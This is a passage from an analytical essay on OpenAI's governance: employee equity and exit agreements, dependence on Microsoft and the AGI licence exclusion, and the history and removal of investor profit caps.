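Many employees could not sell their equity. To sell in December 2024, people had to have received their units more than two years earlier. Goldman reported that only about 400 current and former employees qualified, when OpenAI employed more than 2,000 people. The proceeds were also concentrated in a small group of sellers. According to The Decoder, more than 600 people took part in the October 2025 sale, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Those 75 would have received roughly $2.25 billion, a third of the total.

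The staff's stake has since grown. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, puts the workforce at about 4,000. Since the recapitalization, all stockholders share in any rise in OpenAI's value in proportion to what they own.

### Amoral drift and superstakeholders

Hart and Zingales developed the idea of amoral drift in a paper disputing Milton Friedman's view that companies should pursue only profit. They argue that some harms are cheaper to avoid than to repair. For example, a company can leave coal unburned for less than it would cost anyone to clean the air afterwards, so shareholders who dislike pollution may want it to give up some profit.

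A public company may drift away from what its shareholders want because each of them has so little influence. Suppose a shareholder would pay $1,000 to stop a company from polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers a high price for the shares. If the shareholder's decision has a one in 100,000 chance of settling the takeover, clean air gives them only one cent's worth of reason to refuse, and almost any premium outweighs that. This drift can happen even without a bidder, because many directors believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

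Hart and Zingales discuss remedies such as social commitments in the company's charter, shares with unequal votes, and boards that shareholders cannot easily replace. All of them take power away from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI went further in 2019 and gave its investors no vote on the nonprofit's board.

*Amoral Drift* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees whom OpenAI paid in equity and needed to keep. They are more willing to take risks than ordinary staff. Employees paid only a salary usually want their company to be cautious, because they gain little if a risky project succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails. Equity gives employees a share of the gains. AI researchers also have little to fear from failure, since other companies are eager to hire them.

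The 2019 safeguards did little to constrain employees with a stake in OpenAI's growth. Employees had no vote on the board, and the mission-first clause meant they could not sue if OpenAI gave up profit, but they could still resign. The limits on financial interests covered only directors.

Of the 2019 safeguards, the profit cap came closest to limiting employees' stake in growth, because it applied to them too. However, it limited only the total a holder could receive, so employees below the cap gained from every rise in the unit price. Those who had reached it had nothing to gain from further growth, but they still had a strong reason to want the next tender offer to go ahead.

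*Amoral Drift* considers paying staff partly in shares that depend on meeting safety goals, but identifies two difficulties. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measured it would have great power over people's pay. And a danger that appears decades from now cannot affect a grant that pays out in three years.

### What departing staff had to sign

Equity also gave OpenAI power over individual employees. In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach, according to a passage that Futurism quoted.

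Vox then published the paperwork. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose their units, and in two cases the documents expired after seven days. When one former employee refused to sign and sought a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would be excluded from future tender offers. This was nearly as serious, because he had few other ways to sell.

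Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox found Altman's signature on the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel units or block their sale.

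OpenAI changed the terms in two steps. In May it promised not to cancel vested units and dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from their existing non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

In June 2024, OpenAI gave current and former employees the same limit on share sales and let former employees who worked for competitors take part. It also said it would stop enforcing a clause that let it buy out former employees at fair market value at any time it chose, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). If too many people wanted to sell, current employees would still have priority. That December, OpenAI guaranteed that eligible current employees could sell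 the full $10 million in shares, but guaranteed former ones only $2 million.

Until May 2024, the people best placed to report that a safeguard had failed could lose a great deal of money by doing so. The scarcity of public complaints from former staff before then is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

However, the exit terms probably do not explain the staff letter of November 2023, because many of the staff evidently did not know about them. An employee who resigned in June 2024 told colleagues on Slack that he had been "shocked and angered" when news of the terms broke, and Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company.

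### Does equity explain why the staff backed Altman?

The best evidence that equity influenced the staff is the timing. When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was in the final stages of a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure from that spring. By the next day, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the sale to collapse or go through at a lower valuation. That night the sale appeared safe again, because the staff were working to bring Altman back. Chan Loui thinks it is obvious that the employees wanted him back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit".

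A financial stake does not prove that employees acted because of it, though, and other explanations fit the same events. Many employees may have been loyal to Altman, but that loyalty is hard to separate from money. Bloomberg reported Altman's testimony that he had given early employees some of his own equity interests, worth "a multiple of" the $3.75 million he donated to the nonprofit. Employees also had good reason to distrust a decision that the board would not explain. Someone with no units could have signed for that reason, or because they thought, as Rosie Campbell did, that OpenAI's work would be in worse hands at Microsoft.

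Peer pressure may have added many signatures. Hart and Zingales's reasoning about shareholders applies here too. One signature more or less among 700 would not change the result, so an employee who privately sided with the board had little reason to hold out against everyone else.

The staff's threat to join Microsoft does not show whether money or loyalty motivated them. If they had left, their OpenAI units might have become nearly worthless. An employee who cared mainly about money would therefore have wanted the threat to succeed without anyone leaving, but so would one who was loyal to Altman and liked working at OpenAI.

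Some people acted against their financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement although he expected to lose his equity by refusing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes his later accusation that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. In June 2024, he, six other former employees and four anonymous current employees signed an open letter about the risks of AI and the lack of oversight, according to CNBC (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that nine former employees joined the appeal to the attorneys general in April 2025 and that twelve filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit.

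These cases show that equity did not decide everyone's behaviour, but they are weak evidence about the majority. The groups include at most 32 people. Most had already left OpenAI, and the only current employees among them hid their names. Equity most likely strengthened a revolt that also had other causes. Nothing public shows whether the revolt would have been large enough without it.

OpenAI's own records could help show why employees signed the letter. About 70 of the 770 employees had not signed by Monday. If they held unusually little equity, money would look like a more important motive for those who did sign. Loyalty would look more important if most of the 70 had joined recently and barely knew Altman. The order of the signatures would also help, because people who signed before the letter was popular cannot have been following the crowd.

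Employees' motives would be even clearer if the board made a costly decision, explained it fully and left Altman in his job. Those protecting their equity would still object, while those who had acted in 2023 out of loyalty or distrust would have much less reason to. The two model delays that Zico Kolter's committee requested come close to this, so it would be useful to know how the staff reacted.

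## Dependence on Microsoft and the exclusion of AGI from its licence

Like its staff, Microsoft was hard for OpenAI to replace. It was OpenAI's largest investor and for years its only cloud supplier, and in November 2023 it was ready to hire all of OpenAI's staff. But one of the 2019 safeguards gave the nonprofit some power over Microsoft. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

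### What Microsoft gave and what it received

Microsoft began supplying OpenAI with discounted computing in 2016, in exchange for recognition as a sponsor. After OpenAI created the for-profit, Microsoft made three large investments in it, then invested another $750 million in late 2024. The terms of the three large investments come from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit that sets out the undisputed facts.

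| Date | Investment | Ceiling on Microsoft's return | Computing and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft builds a supercomputer, becomes the exclusive cloud supplier and gets an exclusive one-year licence to sell one model |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More supercomputing capacity, wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | More capacity again, wider rights to the technology |

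Much of the $13 billion was reportedly credit for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, though the court's summary does not separate credit from cash. The three ceilings add up to a maximum return of $92 billion, which is what Microsoft was aiming for in early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

Microsoft also earned money that a cap on investment returns could not limit. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, wrote in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed the capped return. Quartz (2026) reported recorded testimony from a Microsoft executive that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship by the time of the trial.

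Many accounts put Microsoft's stake at 49%, but they disagree about whether this meant equity or a share of profits. The court's summary supports a share of profits. In 2019 Microsoft received a convertible partnership interest with a right to profits up to the ceiling, and the summary gives no ownership percentage for any of the three deals. Fortune (2025) likewise described what investors bought as a capped share of future profits. Microsoft got an ordinary ownership stake only in the October 2025 recapitalization. OpenAI (2025) put that stake at about 27%, or 32.5% before its recent funding rounds. If the 49% figure is right, it was most likely Microsoft's share of profits until it reached its ceiling.

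Microsoft had no vote on who governed OpenAI, but it could veto some decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, describes investors' approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by the money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. OpenAI therefore could not convert the for-profit into another kind of company without Microsoft's approval.

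Microsoft could also see much of what happened inside OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft won the right to place 20 of its full-time employees there, a number that could later grow to one for every ten OpenAI employees. After Altman's return, Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on the nonprofit's board. According to a court document published by Law360, the observer was Deannah Templeton, and Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, after antitrust regulators began to investigate.

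### How dependence can defeat control without a vote

If the nonprofit's directors had wanted to hold back a profitable product on safety grounds and Microsoft had objected, Microsoft could not have outvoted them. But OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's machines, had agreed to use no other cloud, and needed Microsoft's next investment to train larger models. The directors would have had to consider how holding the product back might hurt OpenAI in the next round of negotiations, even without a threat from Microsoft.

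Altman described this dependence himself. After Musk complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, Altman texted him in October that OpenAI could not compete with Google's DeepMind without "many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed "the best way for us to get that with the least compromise". The exchange appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Four months later, while negotiating the second investment, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft a lot of money quickly.

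The clearest example of dependence changing OpenAI's conduct comes from 2022. Mira Murati wrote in notes that year, which lawyers raised in her deposition, that the goal people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, considered this necessary to justify the next investment. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business for corporate customers. Microsoft could influence what OpenAI worked on without a board seat, because it could attach a revenue target to its investment.

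Other exchanges are weaker evidence. In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and told him sooner was best. But Altman had already said he hoped to start by the end of the month, because OpenAI was short of computing capacity and users were getting poor service. OpenAI would probably have launched the subscription at about the same time without Nadella's encouragement.

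Microsoft's licence also limited the directors because, if they had broken with Microsoft, they could not easily have taken back technology it already held. Altman told Musk in 2020 that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products. Microsoft later obtained broader rights and OpenAI's "know-how", which its embedded employees could help it absorb.

The directors also could not keep the staff from following Altman to Microsoft. During the weekend of his dismissal, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary for them and estimated that hiring the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Microsoft's machines, licence and job offers meant that OpenAI's work could have continued there without the nonprofit. Closing the company, or letting it collapse, was therefore a poor way for the directors to stop work they thought was dangerous.

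Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving so much of its core development to another company, according to GeekWire. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build a second supercomputer for its own researchers. In an April 2022 email, he worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen the young Microsoft to supply software for its personal computers, and Microsoft later outgrew it.

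This mutual dependence gave OpenAI some bargaining power, and it won concessions such as keeping the right to sell its own technology despite Microsoft's exclusive licence. But OpenAI's management could use that power for commercial ends as easily as the board could use it for the mission. In February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft whose objectives included removing the nonprofit from "formal control". The stated reason was to reduce "private benefit risk", the legal term for the risk that a charity ends up serving private interests. The plan shows that OpenAI's leaders already saw nonprofit control as a legal complication for a growing business, nearly three years before they publicly proposed ending it.

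Musk's lawyers selected many of these documents to support his case, so the documents probably overrepresent moments of pressure and deference. The court never decided whether Microsoft had gained control in practice. Microsoft's law firm, Dechert (2026), reported that the judge dismissed all of Musk's claims, including the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust, after the jury found that he had sued too late.

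### How the AGI exclusion was meant to work

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. The contract between the two companies, which became public at the trial, defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

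The nonprofit's board would decide whether a system met the definition. If it declared AGI, Microsoft would have no right to that system or to later ones, and the nonprofit could decide who used them and on what terms. Accounts differ on what would have happened to older models. According to GeekWire, a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models, while *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes it as voiding all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The 2019 announcement fits GeekWire's narrower version better, because it describes a licence to pre-AGI technology and sets no time limit on it.

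On paper, the AGI exclusion was one of the strongest of the 2019 safeguards because it limited who could control the technology, while the profit cap limited how much money an investor could take out. It also addressed the problem of the lasting licence, since Microsoft could not keep a copy of a system it had never received.

But the definition was hard to apply. The phrase "most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most tasks, or most of what employers pay for, with or without physical labour. A system might also outperform people in tests long before businesses could rely on it. The directors would have had to settle these questions using information largely from OpenAI's managers, and could expect Microsoft to contest the answer.

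Dependence on Microsoft made it even harder for the board to declare that OpenAI had built AGI. Running an AGI for the public's benefit would take enormous computing power, which OpenAI bought from Microsoft under their contracts. A declaration would have ended Microsoft's access to the most valuable technology OpenAI had ever built, while OpenAI still needed Microsoft to supply the computers to run it. The exclusive cloud agreement was an obstacle to arranging another supplier in advance.

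### The reported profit threshold

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial test for AGI. Willison quotes its account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion.

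Unlike the Charter's test, this one measures profit rather than what a system can do. A system could outperform people at most work without earning its owner $100 billion, for example if competitors offered similar systems and prices fell. The board might then have had to leave a system that met the Charter's definition of AGI inside Microsoft's licence because it was not profitable enough. A much narrower system could earn that sum by dominating one large market.

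The financial test also reduced how much investors could lose from the exclusion. Under the Charter's definition, the board could have declared AGI while Microsoft was still far from reaching its profit cap, and Microsoft would have lost access to the future models from which it expected to profit. The financial test let the board declare AGI, and so give the nonprofit exclusive control of it, only once OpenAI's systems were capable of generating enough profit to pay the early investors their maximum returns.

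The threshold for declaring AGI may also have been rising. The ceiling on Microsoft's 2023 investment started at $60 billion and was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, to $72 billion that year and about $86 billion the next. If the threshold followed the ceilings, AGI would have become harder to declare each year.

The test left some room for judgment because it concerned the ability to generate profits, not profits already earned. OpenAI could have used a forecast to argue that it had met the test. The contract shown at the trial dates from 2019 and contains the Charter's definition, so it doesn't settle how the companies worded the later test or who would have judged the forecast.

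### The clause as leverage in 2025

By 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, believed the company was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's, Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it, according to Futurism's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft was reportedly worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early, and that people saw the power to declare it as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights.

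Microsoft responded by using its veto over the conversion of OpenAI's for-profit into a public benefit corporation. Some of OpenAI's new funding depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* relays a report by The Information that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. The restriction in the title gave Microsoft another reason to renegotiate. If OpenAI declared AGI before 2030, Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's best systems while its contract still kept it from building an equivalent.

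The AGI clause was one of many terms the companies were negotiating. They disagreed about how large a stake Microsoft should receive. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Because the companies settled all these terms together, outsiders cannot tell what Microsoft gave up in return for the change to the AGI clause alone.

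### What replaced it

The agreement of 28 October 2025 ended the main part of the exclusion. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it could otherwise use until 2030. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had a reason to resist, so it made sense for an outside panel to settle the question between the two businesses. But the panel couldn't keep AGI from Microsoft, which would have the models whatever the panel decided.

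In a joint statement published by OpenAI in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft's exclusive licence continued. Willison quotes another passage in which they said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. They issued the statement as OpenAI announced new partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and supply it with chips.

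Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment to its agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap that The Information put at $38 billion. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, read that phrase as the end of the AGI condition. On the published terms, an AGI declaration would no longer change Microsoft's licence to the models or OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

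Each company became less dependent on the other over the same period. Six days after the recapitalization, OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing agreement with Amazon. By June 2026 Microsoft was releasing its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). A future OpenAI board that wanted to refuse Microsoft something could more easily buy computing elsewhere. But OpenAI had also committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases, so it needed revenue and outside capital even more than before.

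### Was the exclusion hollow?

The board never declared AGI, so the clause never kept any system from Microsoft. This is the strongest evidence for calling the exclusion hollow. The vague definition and OpenAI's reliance on Azure would have made a declaration risky. The financial test, if The Information described it correctly, would have ruled one out until OpenAI could expect profits of about $100 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion.

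The board never used the clause, but this proves little by itself. The exclusion was meant for a system that OpenAI had not yet announced, so for most of the time it was in force there was nothing to apply it to. The profit threshold is better evidence, because it suggests that OpenAI had weakened the safeguard two years before the recapitalization in return for an investment it badly needed.

Microsoft's behaviour suggests that the AGI clause still had force. Microsoft had lawyers, full knowledge of the contract and its own staff inside OpenAI, yet it reportedly held up the restructuring to get rid of the clause. It would have had little reason to do so if it were sure that OpenAI could never use it. Microsoft's concern is harder to explain if the $100 billion profit test was clear and binding, since OpenAI was nowhere near that level. Perhaps the wording left OpenAI more freedom than the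 press reports suggest, or Microsoft may have been thinking about the early 2030s, when OpenAI's profits could approach the threshold.

Either way, the clause gave OpenAI bargaining power. Its value to the public depended on who would have used it and why. Altman could have threatened to declare AGI simply to get better terms from Microsoft, and the threat would have worked just as well if he never intended to reserve AGI for the nonprofit. The directors could have kept the exclusion to protect the mission and offered Microsoft something else, such as a larger stake. Instead, OpenAI gave Microsoft access to AGI as part of a settlement that let OpenAI raise more capital.

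The exclusion was therefore weak by 2025, but probably not empty. Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board had a contractual basis for withholding the most powerful systems from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, although using it would have meant a dispute over the definition of AGI and over computing power. The case for the safeguard would be much stronger if minutes showed that the directors had decided how to recognise AGI, or had arranged another cloud supplier for when they declared it.

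## The cap on profits and the investors who wanted it removed

The 2019 rules limited the money OpenAI's investors could take out as well as the technology Microsoft could use. In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever said it would have been preferable for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until its mission was complete, but data centres cost too much. The profit cap was meant to let OpenAI become a nonprofit again once it had paid investors and employees what it owed them.

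OpenAI abolished the disputed caps in October 2025, while it was still losing money, so they had not yet deprived any investor of a payment.

### How the cap worked

An investor received the smaller of two amounts:

payout = the lesser of (share of returns) and (cap multiple × sum invested)

Any part of an investor's share above the cap would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch illustrated the rule in 2019 with a $10 million investment, which at a multiple of 100 could return at most $1 billion. If the investor's share came to $1.5 billion, $500 million of it would go to the nonprofit. If it came to $900 million, the investor would keep all of it because it was below the cap.

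How big OpenAI had to become before a cap took effect depended on the price at which the investor bought in. Someone who invests $10 million at a valuation of $1 billion owns 1% of the company. That 1% is worth 100 times as much only when the company is worth $100 billion. So, if no new shares dilute the investor's stake, a cap binds when:

value of the company > cap multiple × valuation at entry

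A 100-times cap on an investment made at a $300 billion valuation would limit returns only if the company became worth more than $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the US economy. Such a cap would be a limit in name only, and according to TechCrunch, some people saw the whole scheme that way in 2019.

But the investors whose returns were capped at 100 times their investment bought in far more cheaply. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla put in $50 million for 5% of OpenAI, which implies a valuation of about $1 billion. A 5% stake would have reached his $5 billion cap at a valuation of $100 billion, which OpenAI passed in 2024. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, it would have been worth $25 billion, and he could have kept only $5 billion. New shares must have shrunk his stake since 2019, but the cap would still have limited his return unless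 the stake had fallen below 1%.

Over about six years, the first-round cap came within reach. It still hadn't redirected any money, because it applied to payouts and OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* put the company's projected cash burn at $115 billion through 2029.

The cap also did little to reduce commercial pressure, because an extra dollar of profit is worth as much to investors who haven't reached their ceiling as it is to any ordinary shareholder. Microsoft had the same reason to press for revenue in 2022 as it would have had without a cap. This is the best argument that the cap was hollow as a restraint on conduct, even if it was a sound promise about who would eventually get the money.

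### The ceilings in the trial evidence

OpenAI expected to give later investors lower multiples but didn't publish them. Some became public through Musk's lawsuit. The agreements expressed each holder's ceiling as a dollar sum called a "target redemption amount". The Next Web reported the University of Michigan's ceiling from a court exhibit. The nonprofit's ceiling comes from David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, as reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). The other figures come from the court's summary of Microsoft's three deals.

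| Holder | Sum invested | Ceiling | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| The nonprofit, for its intellectual property | $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

The cap multiples fell, as OpenAI had said they would. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", which fits Microsoft's second deal. Michigan's $2 billion was the most that OpenAI could have owed the university, though The Next Web treated it as a return the university had already made.

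According to Schizer, OpenAI needed to make $275 billion under the 2023 agreement to pay every holder in full. Microsoft's part was $92 billion, a third of the total. The nonprofit's part was 2.2%, which is probably the source of the widely reported "about 2%" figure for its stake. That leaves roughly $177 billion for employees and other investors, most of whose terms are still private.

Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. His comparison leaves out the nonprofit's most valuable right, its claim to everything OpenAI made after the first $275 billion. A charity might reasonably accept 2.2% of the early money in exchange for all of the later money, but only if it keeps a realistic chance of receiving it.

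### The rule that let the ceilings rise

In 2023, The Economist's *Non-profit motives* mentioned in parentheses that the cap of 100 times would rise by 20% a year from 2025, "thanks to a rule change". If the increases compound, the multiple after *t* years is 100 × 1.2^*t*, which is 249 after five years, 619 after ten and 3,834 after twenty. Investors below the cap would then reach it only if their stake grew in value by more than 20% a year on average.

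*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* noted that OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged the change. The trial confirmed it for Microsoft. In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's managers told its board that the $92 billion would rise with inflation, and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said the sum would more than double in under four years, which is true only if the increases compound. The court's summary applies the 20% increase only to the $60 billion ceiling from 2023, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's older investments had the same term.

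Published accounts don't identify who approved the change for the nonprofit. OpenAI most likely conceded the term while negotiating Microsoft's $10 billion investment, since it appears in Microsoft's papers from the month of that investment.

Critics say the rule hollowed out the cap because every increase for investors reduced what the nonprofit would otherwise receive. Schizer made this point at the trial. Musk went further, claiming that the 2023 investment had removed the caps altogether (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of his earlier testimony that capped profits were compatible with OpenAI's nonprofit commitments. Musk answered, "It depends on how high the cap is," and said that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was really a for-profit (Ortutay, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026).

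Musk's claim that the caps disappeared in 2023 is overstated. Microsoft still had a cap, and Piedmont Exedra, in its report on Nadella's testimony, dated its end to the 2025 restructuring. But Musk's point about how high the cap was is fair, because the company may never reach a cap that grows by 20% a year.

A rising cap has some merit. A fixed sum loses value while investors wait, which gives them a reason to push for early payment, and OpenAI had hoped to postpone returns until it had built safe AGI. Investors in risky companies also expect high returns, and Nadella told Molo that he could just as well have written "zero" or "negative" where he had written 92. However, Microsoft's terms covered inflation separately, and a smaller increase would also have rewarded patience.

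### What investors demanded in 2024 and 2025

The investors who made their money conditional on a new structure also set deadlines. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, the autumn 2024 investors gave OpenAI two years, and investors in the 2025 round led by SoftBank gave it until the end of that year. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* put the amount investors could reportedly claw back at $26.6 billion, plus interest.

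The reports differ on how much investment was at risk. Subtracting the $6.6 billion raised in the 2024 round from Obsolete's total leaves $20 billion at risk in the SoftBank round. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reported that SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion, putting $10 billion at risk. By either account, OpenAI stood to lose well over $10 billion across the two rounds if it kept its old structure.

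OpenAI argued for changing its structure in a post on 27 December 2024, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. It wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted to back it but at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

The post described the old structure as an obstacle for the nonprofit too, because it did not let the nonprofit "easily do more than control the for-profit". The nonprofit's main financial asset was a claim on distant profits, so it had little to spend. Shares in a PBC would give it wealth much sooner.

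OpenAI did not say in the post that it would remove the caps, but Fortune (2024) inferred that any limit on investors' returns was likely to change under an ordinary corporate structure. Altman made the change explicit in a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI published. He wrote that the "complex capped-profit structure" had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

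The same letter confirmed that the nonprofit would stay in control. Obsolete had described the investors' conditions as requiring an end to nonprofit control, yet they went ahead when OpenAI kept a form of that control and dropped only the caps. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion around the time the restructuring closed. Investors were evidently willing to accept a nonprofit that appointed the directors, as long as their shares were uncapped.

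### Would anyone pay to remove a cap that did not bind?

Obsolete inferred from investors' fight to remove the caps that they thought OpenAI might reach them. Altman seemed to argue that several companies would build AGI and that none would earn the trillions people once imagined. If that were right, no investor would reach a cap or have a reason to fight for its removal.

The argument is good, but investors could want the cap removed even if they thought it would probably never bind. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million with a cap of 6 times the investment and sees a 5% chance of a 50-fold return. If that return came, the cap would take away $440 million. On average, then, the cap costs the investor $22 million, more than twice the original investment. Venture investors make much of their money from rare, huge successes, so a cap on those successes is expensive for them.

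OpenAI says it removed the profit cap to simplify its structure. Under the old terms, each investor had negotiated a separate cap. To value one investor's claim, a buyer had to know how much OpenAI owed everyone else and how fast those sums were growing. Obsolete doubted that this complexity put investors off more than the caps themselves did, but offered no direct evidence.

A stock market listing would have made the old terms even harder to keep. Buyers on an exchange need interchangeable shares, and claims with different caps aren't interchangeable. The price of a capped share would also stop rising as it neared the cap, because nobody would pay more than the remaining payout. So OpenAI had a reason to remove the caps before a listing even if it thought they were harmless.

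The economist Luigi Zingales, who opposed the restructuring, took the opposite view of investors' motives. Obsolete quotes him as saying that a cap of 100 times "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds", so the real aim must have been to escape the nonprofit's mandate. But only the earliest investors had that cap. Microsoft's last large investment was capped at 6 times, a serious limit for anyone who expects OpenAI to become one of the world's most valuable companies.

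Microsoft's numbers are the strongest sign that the caps had begun to matter. By October 2025, after one increase of 20%, its cap stood at between $104 billion and $110 billion before inflation, depending on which of its investments the increase covered. In the recapitalization, it exchanged this capped claim on future profits for shares worth $135 billion. The shares also cover $750 million that Microsoft invested in late 2024 on undisclosed terms, but an investment of that size is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

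The other holders also gave up something. The nonprofit's share of the first $275 billion had been 2.2%, and it now received 26% of the company. Part of that increase was needed to get the attorneys general's consent, since a charity cannot simply give its assets away. Still, investors who were certain that OpenAI would never reach the caps would have had little reason to accept such a large increase just to simplify the legal structure.

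### What the nonprofit gave up and what it got

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had a reported stake of about 2% and the right to all profits above the cap. According to OpenAI, it received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant (a right to receive more shares later). The nonprofit's directors consulted independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Early in 2025, newspapers had estimated the nonprofit's likely stake at only about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as between 9% and 19% of the company.

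Whether 26% was a fair exchange depends mostly on how much OpenAI will eventually earn. The table below uses Schizer's figures to compare the nonprofit's entitlement with and without the caps. It assumes the nonprofit would have received a steady 2.2% until OpenAI had paid every holder up to their cap. The third column assumes the 20% rule applied to every holder and OpenAI made no payouts for ten years.

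| Total paid to all holders | Nonprofit's part under the 2023 ceilings | Nonprofit's part after ten years of increases | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $22 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

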